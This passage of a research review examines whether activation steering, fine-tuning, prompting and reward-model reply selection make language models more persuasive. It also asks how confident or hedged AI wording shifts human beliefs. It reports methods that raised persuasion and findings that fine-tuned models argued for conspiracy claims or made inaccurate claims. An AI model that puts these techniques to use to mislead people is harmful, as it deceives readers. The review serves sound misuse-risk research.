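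Emotional tone is closer to what a fraudster or propagandist might want to control. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 8B toward six emotions at several strengths and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. At moderate strengths, readers noticed the intended emotion and could still follow the text. The effect varied greatly by emotion. Partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in ratings a factor accounts for, was 0.616 for disgust and 0.042 for surprise. The raters judged how emotional the text was, but the study did not test whether it persuaded them.

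Even a single rhetorical device may need more than one direction, and if so, persuasiveness as a whole probably does too. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from sincere ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. A probe trained on one site worked fairly well on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. But when the researchers applied both probes to the same posts, the lists of the most rhetorical questions often overlapped by less than 20%. Some probes responded to a stance that ran through a long argument, and others to the grammar of a short question.

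### What a probe can tell about persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on whole conversations. They had GPT-4o write dialogues in which one speaker tries to persuade another, fed the dialogues to Llama 3.2 3B, and recorded its activations. Each probe then turned an activation h into a probability for each possible label:

p = softmax(W h + b)

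W contains one list of weights per label, b adds a constant to each label's score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. One probe predicted whether the persuasion succeeded. Another predicted whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility, and five more predicted the listener's personality traits. About 100 examples per label were enough to train them.

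The researchers applied the probes after each turn of other conversations, including real ones in which one person asked another to donate to charity. In one of these, the estimated probability of success dropped sharply when the listener wrote, "I just can't see doing that". It rose again near the end, when the speakers exchanged friendly goodbyes, although nobody had changed their mind. The probe was most accurate around the middle of the charity conversations and near the end of conversations written by GPT models, which is where the listeners in each usually decided.

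This pattern suggests that the probe mostly detects whether the listener is agreeing. It helps find when someone gives in, but it reveals little about what made the argument work. The strategy probe comes closer to the persuader's technique, but its labels are uncertain because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only modestly about which strategy a message used (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Anyone building a steering direction from such examples would have the same trouble sorting them by strategy.

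### Why detecting a trait does not give control over it

Jaipersaud and colleagues did not steer any models. Success at detecting persuasion would not guarantee success at producing it, because a signal can predict persuasion without causing it.

The same point has a mathematical form. Let g be the list of numbers that describes how much a trait in the model's output changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. For a small push along a direction r,

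change in the trait ≈ α (g · r)

A probe is trained to find a direction w that predicts the trait, but the training doesn't use g. Suppose the first number in an activation indicates whether the text so far contains an emotional appeal, and the second determines whether the model will write one. If the two always rise together in the training examples, a probe can predict perfectly from the first number alone, with w = (1, 0). But g is (0, 1), so g · w is zero, and steering along w doesn't affect whether the model writes an emotional appeal.

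In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer onward, a probe could tell the two kinds of question apart perfectly, but the model still often made up an answer. The researchers tried to make it decline more often by steering with the difference between the model's mean activations on the two kinds of question, but it fabricated more. A direction that did make it decline was about 83 degrees from one that detected invented places. For another trait, whether the model wrapped its output in formatting marks, one direction both detected the behavior and switched it off.

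Better methods can narrow the gap between detecting a trait and steering it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect the model's later computation. The probes' median accuracy at detecting a concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with them improved substantially and often matched difference in means. Ordinary probes had evidently relied in part on information that predicts a trait without causing it. A probe's confidence about an individual case is also a poor guide to how steering will affect it. On medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* reports no correlation between the two (r = −0.002).

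### Steering and fine-tuning for persuasion attempts

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of steering toward persuasion. It adapts the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, a benchmark by Kowal and colleagues with 600 claims in six categories that range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. For each claim, a simulated user says they don't believe it, the model replies, and a second model judges whether the reply tries to change the user's mind. Chang and colleagues removed the original benchmark's instruction to persuade so they could see whether a model would try anyway.

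Researchers steered Qwen2.5 7B with directions for three traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). They also built a direction for persuasion from 36 pairs of replies, each with one reply that tried to persuade and one that didn't. The pairs came from the benchmark, which should have given this direction an advantage.

None of the four directions reliably raised the rate of persuasion attempts, although steering did have an effect, since the model showed the three personality traits. Steering single layers slightly lowered attempts in most categories. The main exception was the hallucination direction, which raised attempts on conspiracy claims from 24% to 28%. Steering all layers together raised attempts a little on facts and conspiracy claims and lowered them on some other topics. The persuasion direction did no better than the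 others. On plainly harmful claims, the model never attempted to persuade, with or without steering.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Chang and colleagues trained the same model on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about uncontroversial topics, after removing arguments that used false claims. The model then tried to persuade more often in every category except controversial issues:

| Type of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after fine-tuning |
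|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining control, such as ignoring laws on AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

Fine-tuning also changed the style of the replies. Asked about fresh and bottled juice, the original model described the merits of both, while the fine-tuned one called the taste of fresh juice "simply unparalleled". In another experiment, fine-tuning on malicious replies raised how often the model tried to argue for conspiracy claims to 70%, and cut how often it tried to argue for true facts from 91% to 6%.

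Steering may have failed where fine-tuning worked because arguing for a claim requires choosing a side and finding reasons, which a constant push on the activations may not supply. Fine-tuning can change many parts of the model and make its response depend on the topic. Another possible explanation is that 36 pairs were too few, or too varied, to give a coherent direction. Chang and colleagues did not test these explanations, and they studied only one model and one set of persuasive arguments. Their scoring also counted only arguments in favor of a claim, so a steered model that argued strongly against a controversial claim would have been scored as making no attempt.

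For misuse, the bigger limitation is that the study measured unprompted attempts to persuade. These are a real concern for developers, who might train a sales assistant on innocent arguments and find that it also argues for conspiracy theories. But a person who wants propaganda would ask for it, and Kowal and colleagues had already found that both open and closed models frequently tried to persuade users on harmful topics when instructed to. The failure of steering to produce spontaneous persuasion therefore offers little reassurance about deliberate misuse.

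### Reversed effects and damaged text

Even where a usable direction exists, steering does not have the same effect on every prompt. Braun and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with their 36 sets of questions. For each one, they compared the scores that the model gave to the two possible answers:

m = score of the answer that shows the trait − score of the answer that does not

effect of steering = m with steering − m without steering

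On average, steering made the desired answer more likely, but for about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the trait. These reversals don't always change the answer, since a model that strongly prefers one option may still choose it. They would be a serious problem for a company that needs every reply to have the same tone, but they matter less to someone who sends many messages and needs only some to work.

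It is hard to predict which traits will respond to steering. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the two groups of training examples were further apart relative to the spread within each group. But Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found almost no correlation (r = −0.045) across 50 behaviors between steering success and the distance between the groups' averages. The two results are compatible because Bas and Novak did not adjust for spread, and groups with very different averages can still overlap if the examples in each vary widely. They also scored written answers, while Braun and colleagues used multiple-choice questions.

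Stronger steering does not solve the problem. As Bas and Novak increased the strength, the trait became more visible up to a point, then faded, while text quality fell throughout. On a scale from 0 to 100, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models given prompts. These figures probably overstate how much careful steering harms answers, because they average all the trials, including those at strengths that severely degraded the text. The scores also came from an automated judge.

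Excessive steering tends to damage text in stages. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries too strongly, the models first invented facts that suited the tone, such as happy events absent from the original article. With even stronger steering, they repeated words associated with the trait. Larger models tolerated stronger steering before this happened. Invented details may not trouble someone writing disinformation, but they are a risk for a fraudster whose story has to match a real bank or a real relative. Repetition would make either kind of text look suspicious.

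Steering can also have subtler effects on properties of a text that it doesn't target. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward or away from 11 behaviors, such as conscientiousness and seeking wealth, and scored 15 other properties of the text. Of 495 statistical tests, 86% showed a significant change. Steered answers were nearly always more ambiguous and more contradictory. They were less formal in 46% of the tests and more formal in 30%. They supported their claims with less evidence in 49% and more in 33%. Writing sounds authoritative largely because of its formality and evidence, so steering toward one trait could undermine another that the same person wants.

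Adarsh and colleagues partly repaired this by adding a second direction for the affected property. This restored the property's original level in about 78% of the cases they tried and usually kept the intended behavior. But they corrected one property at a time, and only in answers where they already knew steering had caused a large change. When they checked 484 of the successful repairs by hand, 26% still had some defect, most often repetition.

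Steering can also have side effects on safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, tested five steering methods on two models and found that steering toward one goal could also change unrelated behavior, such as how readily a model agreed with users or how it judged moral questions. The size of the change depended on the combination of model, method and goal. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can cause misaligned behavior beyond the intended trait. Someone who steers only a model's tone may therefore weaken its safety behavior unintentionally, and developers who steer for legitimate reasons would need to test for this.

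### Steering compared with prompting

Bas and Novak's comparison shows which traits are worth steering at all. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same target behaviors through steering and through a prompt that told it who to be, and scored how strongly each answer showed the trait:

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception and manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
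| Familiar types, such as a pirate or an athlete | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on general dispositions but did much worse on particular identities. Bas and Novak attribute this to the fact that a direction can change how a model speaks but cannot supply facts that the model isn't already using. Professions such as doctor were among the identities where steering did worst. This limits steering toward authority, because sounding like a doctor depends on using the right terms in the right places as well as on manner. The result for deception and manipulation is more worrying, although those scores measure whether the text shows the trait, not whether it deceives anyone.

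In 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, Braun and colleagues found that steering changed the tone and focus of summaries more than prompting did in small models, but about equally in large ones. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. Combining the two gave the strongest control. With an encouraging prompt, Gemma 3 12B needed only about a third as much steering strength to produce a similar shift in sentiment than without it. Steering's advantage in small models matters for misuse because these models are the easiest to run privately. But strong steering also damages small models the most, and a person with a better graphics card could run a larger model and just write a prompt.

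Steering gives a misuser graded control over tone that, like fine-tuning, does not depend on the model continuing to follow an instruction. A prompt can ask for a "slightly" or "very" worried tone, but the result depends on how the model interprets those words. Steering strength can be set to any value, and within a limited range the tone changes gradually, as readers in Diallo and colleagues' study confirmed for several emotions. For persuasive text, however, a plain request usually works better and damages the writing less.

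## Does confident wording persuade people?

A more confident tone helps a deceiver only if it changes what readers think or do. It may lead them to believe a claim more strongly, trust its source more, rely on the source's advice in a decision, or take an action such as sending money. Any of these effects can occur without the others, and most experiments measure only one or two of them.

### The confidence heuristic and its reversal

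People often take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) credits the term to Price and Stone (2004) and summarizes classic research in which audiences judged confident communicators to be more knowledgeable, competent and credible.

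The heuristic makes sense if speakers hedge mainly when they are likely to be wrong. By Bayes' rule, hearing an answer without a hedge should then change a listener's odds that it is right:

odds afterward = odds before × Pr(no hedge | right) / Pr(no hedge | wrong)

Language models leave out hedges nearly as often when they are wrong as when they are right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and the error rates imply that about 89% of right answers had none either. Right answers were therefore about 1.2 times as likely as wrong ones to be unhedged, so a reader who starts out 50% sure of an answer should rise only to about 54% on seeing no hedge. If someone has steered a model to sound sure of everything, that ratio is exactly 1, and the tone gives no information about whether an answer is right. A reader who trusts that tone as they would a knowledgeable person's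 will trust the model's answers too much.

Some research classifies a person's whole manner of speaking as powerful or powerless. Powerless speech is full of hedges, hesitations and questions that seek approval, while powerful speech leaves them out. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) draws on related findings that people with higher status tend to ask fewer questions, say "we" more and "I" less, and use fewer words like "perhaps". Some of the features that make a speaker sound certain may therefore also make them sound authoritative.

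Liu and colleagues cite Tenney and colleagues (2007) and Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) for the finding that the benefits of confidence can reverse once listeners learn that the speaker's claims were false. Saying "I think" allows for a mistake, but a speaker who said "definitely" and was wrong turns out to be a poor judge of their own knowledge, which gives listeners a reason to doubt the next claim too.

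This reversal protects people only if they discover the error. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day has many chances to do so, but the target of a single fraudulent message may find out only after paying.

### Plain statements changed beliefs most

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested how an AI's tone affects belief. They analyzed data from 304 US adults, each of whom judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Participants moved a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), and had to take a side because they could not leave it at 50. They then read an AI response and moved the slider again.

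The responses had two levels of detail and three levels of confidence, and every participant saw all six combinations. Brief responses cited one source and gave one key fact, while detailed ones had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Low-confidence responses contained hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence ones contained phrases such as "undoubtedly" and "I can confidently say", and medium-confidence ones contained neither. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the medium version first and then add the hedges or the emphasis without changing the content.

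The researchers subtracted 50 from each rating, so that its sign shows which side a person is on, and computed two measures:

belief shift = a × (x_p − x_i)

belief switch = 1 if x_p × x_i < 0, and 0 otherwise

Here x_i is the rating before the AI response, x_p is the rating after it, and a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it rejects it. Suppose the AI rejects a claim that someone had rated 60, and the person moves to 45. Then x_i is 10, x_p is −5, and the shift is −1 × (−5 − 10) = 15 points toward the AI. The person has also gone from believing the claim to doubting it. Someone who moves from 90 to 75 shifts by the same 15 points but still believes the claim.

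| Confidence of the AI response | Mean belief shift | Influence of the AI, as rated by participants (0–100) | Cases where belief moved away from the AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (hedges) | 10.6 | 56.7 | 22.7% |
| Medium (plain statement) | 15.6 | 63.1 | 17.6% |
| High (emphasis) | 13.2 | 61.9 | 17.5% |

Both plain and emphatic responses shifted beliefs significantly more than hedged ones did. Only plain responses made people significantly more likely to switch sides, roughly doubling the odds compared with hedged ones.

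The "medium confidence" responses were plain statements that expressed no doubt. Their average shift was 5.0 points larger than that of hedged responses and 2.4 points larger than that of emphatic ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may make a message less persuasive, but they report comparing plain and emphatic responses only with hedged ones, not with each other. The evidence that hedges weaken persuasion is therefore stronger than the evidence that emphasis does.

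Wu and colleagues also noticed that their model left out hedges by default, so it already used the most persuasive tone in the experiment. Someone who wants to mislead people may gain little from making an ordinary model sound surer, unless its developer has trained it to express doubt.

Even removing hedges may increase persuasion less in practice than it did in the experiment. The experiment's hedges included strong disclaimers, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and removing an occasional "might" would probably have less effect.

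In the fact-checking task, the AI was always right, although participants did not know this. Following it was in their interest because they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The share on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. This shows that tone affects how readily people accept true information, but not that confident wording would make them accept a falsehood, which they might recognize from their own knowledge or from a flaw in the argument. Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, some of whom may have been the most resistant to the AI.

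The opinion task had no correct answers, and the AI took the participant's side half the time. Participants' agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. Their beliefs shifted by an average of 10.9 points on opinions, compared with 15.4 on facts.

More detail also increased the shift in people's beliefs by about 3.7 points and made them more likely to switch sides. People who began with strong views moved less, and the AI's tone made much more difference to those who began unsure. In almost 10% of cases, participants misread which side the AI was on, which explains many of the cases where beliefs moved the wrong way. The participants were an unusually receptive group, since 94% reported at least moderate trust in AI and 85% had a college degree.

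### Conviction in conversation

In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid to win them over or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for either the correct or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question.

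When Claude argued for the correct answer to a quiz question, people chose it 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% when a human did. When arguing for a wrong answer, Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did. In a second experiment, the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 argued for wrong answers and reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

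To find out why Claude was more persuasive, the researchers counted three kinds of words in the chats. Hedges included "maybe" and "probably". Boosters, such as "deeply", express a high degree, and maximizers, such as "completely" and "absolutely", express the highest. Liu and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one factor's effect could pass through another:

indirect effect = a × b

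In this formula, a is how much more Claude used a type of word than humans did, and b is the change in compliance associated with one more unit of that type, holding the kind of persuader constant. Claude used more maximizers than humans did (a = 0.15), and maximizers were associated with higher compliance (b = 10.40), for an indirect effect of about 1.5 percentage points. Claude also used fewer hedges, but hedging did not predict compliance.

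When Liu and colleagues analyzed message length, emotional tone and the three types of words together, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point advantage. Message length had a larger estimated effect of 4.8 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Even if the statistical model's assumptions about maximizers are correct, conviction would explain less than a fifth of Claude's advantage.

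This is a correlation, because Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to persuaders but did not randomly assign the wording. In a live conversation, a quiz taker's agreement can also prompt a maximizer, as when "So it's the first one?" gets the reply "Absolutely!" A persuader may also use stronger words when it has a better argument. Liu and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and warn that maximizers may stand in for features they did not measure. DeepSeek used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

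Wu and colleagues did assign wording at random, and found that removing hedges helped but adding emphasis brought no further benefit. The two studies measured different things, since a maximizer such as "completely" can describe a fact rather than the speaker's certainty, and the hedges Wu and colleagues used were more explicit than many of those in the chats. Still, the randomized experiment is the better guide for estimating the effect of a change in tone.

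In the chats, Claude's success rate at the first question was about 13 points above that of human persuaders, but it fell by about one point with each question. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Sometimes participants remained at least 80% confident in the correct answer despite Claude's arguments against it, which suggests that they had recognized the attempt as misleading. After this, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0% to 57.4%, and compliance with human persuaders barely changed.

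Tone may not be the only reason the models lost influence during a single quiz. Both models also repeated the same rhetorical patterns more often than people did, and participants may have learned to recognize them. Whatever the cause, the decline suggests that a deceiver gets more from brief contact with many people than from a long exchange in which the target can check the claims.

### Hedging and reliance

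An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) found that openings such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered users' confidence in an AI's answers and made users less likely to accept them. Lower acceptance helps only when the answer is wrong, and it can do harm by leading people to reject good advice.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the two effects. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, which can see the pieces, picks one and places it. The AI's messages were often vague, and in the recordings used it had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people, who said how confident the AI sounded and whether they would accept the move, undo it or ask for more information. Each person saw one version of the messages:

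| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% | 85.5 |
| Original message and the AI's board | 30.1% | 64.8% | 83.3 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 50.2% | 60.1% | 56.6 |

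With the original messages, participants accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. A description of the piece helped because participants could compare it with the person's request, even though the AI sounded just as confident.

Poelitz and colleagues then added hedges to 36 of the wrong moves and to none of the correct ones. Acceptance of those 36 moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 79% to 74%, a drop that could be due to chance. With the hedges, participants did about as well as those who could see the AI's board.

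The researchers could place the hedges accurately because they already knew which moves were wrong. A working system would have to rely on the model's own uncertainty, and when the researchers tried this, 13 of the 42 hedged moves were correct. Acceptance of those 13 fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the 29 hedged moves that were wrong fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. The AI sounded about equally unsure in both hedged versions, but only accurately placed hedges clearly helped people tell right moves from wrong ones.

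Removing a model's hedges does less harm when they are a poor guide to its errors. Ordinary models leave most of their errors unhedged and hedge some correct answers, so readers lose less when a deceiver removes the hedges than they would if the model hedged only when it was wrong. The loss would grow if developers succeeded in calibrating their models' language and readers learned to depend on it.

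Participants in the puzzle study judged recordings and said what they would do, so the study measured intended reliance. In live use, people can also learn from the results. Poelitz and colleagues cite Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who found that a model's stated confidence influenced whether people thought its answers were correct, but that the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers.

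People also rely on confident answers in languages other than English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models sound too sure in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. In an experiment, bilingual participants relied heavily on the models in every language, although the rates of reliance differed significantly.

The same level of confidence can also sound different in another language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how likely, from its wording, an AI seemed to think its answer was correct. Participants answered with a range, which averaged 39% to 61% in English. Japanese speakers heard less confidence in the most assured expressions than speakers of most other languages, and Italian and Hindi speakers heard more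 confidence in the most doubtful ones. A translated hedge may therefore give a stronger or weaker warning than the original.

### Authoritative and exaggerated wording

Genç and colleagues tested whether an authoritative tone persuades people to donate money. They had 360 people chat for three minutes with a fundraising chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot had eight versions, each authoritative or submissive, optimistic or pessimistic, and rational or emotional. The researchers instructed the authoritative versions to make statements instead of asking questions, say "we" more than "I", and avoid expressing uncertainty. Participants then said how much of a virtual €10 they would give to the chatbot's fictional charity.

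Authority made no significant difference to donations or trust. The submissive fundraisers seemed slightly more benevolent, but the difference was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05).

This result is weak evidence about whether powerful speech persuades people, because participants could barely tell the styles apart. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% identified the authority style correctly. Fewer than one in four recognized a submissive fundraiser when it was also optimistic, perhaps because optimism itself sounds confident. In 800 sample replies, the submissive versions used "I" and "me" more often but did not differ significantly in how much certainty they expressed, so the experiment may have tested pronouns more than authority.

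The same data show why researchers should measure trust and action separately. Participants who trusted the fundraiser more also gave more, with each additional point of trust associated with another €0.97. But when Genç and colleagues made the fundraiser pessimistic, people tended to give slightly more (again p = 0.05) even though they found it less trustworthy and less competent. Generous people may be more trusting, or a bleak message may make a cause seem urgent while making the messenger less appealing. In either case, a tone that raises trust will not necessarily raise payments, and fraudsters can succeed with people who doubt them.

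Exaggerated language did not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

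Marusich and colleagues found that only neutral explanations significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with showing its prediction alone. The increase was close to significant for mildly persuasive explanations and smaller for extremely persuasive ones, although the researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because the style made them suspicious.

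Overall accuracy did not change significantly in any group, apparently because the explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, which gave them an unusual opportunity to discount an AI that oversold its predictions. The extreme explanations also used manipulative and flowery language, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of certainty. Even so, as in the study by Wu and colleagues, an ordinary, matter-of-fact style did at least as well as a forceful one.

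### Steered text and human readers

The researchers who ran the tone experiments described above changed wording with prompts or edits, or analyzed existing conversations. None steered a model's activations. Other researchers have shown steered text to people, but they studied different traits or different responses. For example, Diallo and colleagues asked readers to rate emotional text, and Xu asked readers to rate analogies. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) had people rank three explanations of an AI's certainty, one of them produced with a form of steering. These studies show that readers can notice or appreciate the effects of steering, but they did not measure whether readers' beliefs changed.

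*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) measured how steering a model affects people, although the trait it tested was sociability rather than confidence. The researchers steered a model to seek or avoid a relationship with its users and varied the steering strength. Participants used it over 20 daily sessions, so the researchers could estimate how people's preferences changed with both strength and time. A similar study could test confidence by showing randomly chosen readers the same false claim, generated at several strengths of confidence steering, then measuring their beliefs and whether they acted on them.

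None of these studies steered a model toward confidence and then measured what people believed or did. If steering only removed hedges, the results from Wu and colleagues would be a reasonable guide to its effect. But Adarsh and colleagues found that steering toward other traits often left a text with less evidence and more contradictions. Since more detailed answers were more persuasive, a steered text could sound surer and still persuade fewer people.

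## What moves people more than tone

In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, more detailed answers shifted beliefs further, and much larger studies suggest that information is a main reason AI persuades people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, usually chatted with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 points across the conditions tested, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

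Part of this effect comes from the chat format. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, roughly two-fifths of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

### The number of claims

The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, including moral reframing (tying an argument to the listener's own values), did worse than the basic instruction.

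Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

This is strong evidence that asking a model for facts makes it more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the number of facts is the reason. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of facts, and an instruction to use evidence may also change how well a model argues.

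### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also made models more persuasive with a reward model, which is a model trained to score text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score:

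reply sent = the yᵢ with the highest R(c, yᵢ)

Here c is the conversation so far, yᵢ is one of the possible replies, and R is the predicted change in belief. The persuading model's weights stay the same, so this method selects good replies without teaching the model to write better ones.

If the replies' true persuasive effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of ρ with those effects, then choosing the best-scoring of 12 replies adds about 1.6 × ρ × σ to the effect on average. The gain is zero if the scores are unrelated to persuasiveness (ρ = 0) or if all the replies are equally persuasive (σ = 0).

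Selection added an average of 2.3 points for two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. The 8B model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Proprietary models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less.

Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning makes a model try to persuade more often, but that does not necessarily make it succeed more often.

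Later training also made more difference than size. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training adds about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore not be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

But the improved Llama 3.1 8B could not run entirely on a laptop, because a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o chose its replies. To reproduce the result privately, an operator would have to train an open-weight model to choose replies, which would require many conversations with measured changes in belief. Such data is hard to get. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) withheld most of the transcripts from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, partly because others could use them to train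 persuasive models.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Across all conversations in the 2025 study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model to select replies lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training has a persuasive effect of 15.9 points and makes about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

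The inaccuracies do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, its persuasive effect did not change significantly, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model told to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones.

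False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. In text conversations about ten UK policy proposals, the persuader was either a person or a leading proprietary model instructed to provide information. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

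| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made about 54% more checkable claims afterward, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could be due to chance.

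The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. Its messages had averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With messages of about 55 words and a delay of 92 seconds, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters was then zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points.

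People who talked to the limited AI gave ratings about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much. This suggests that the limits mainly reduced the information people received, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of fewer claims, shorter messages and slower replies.

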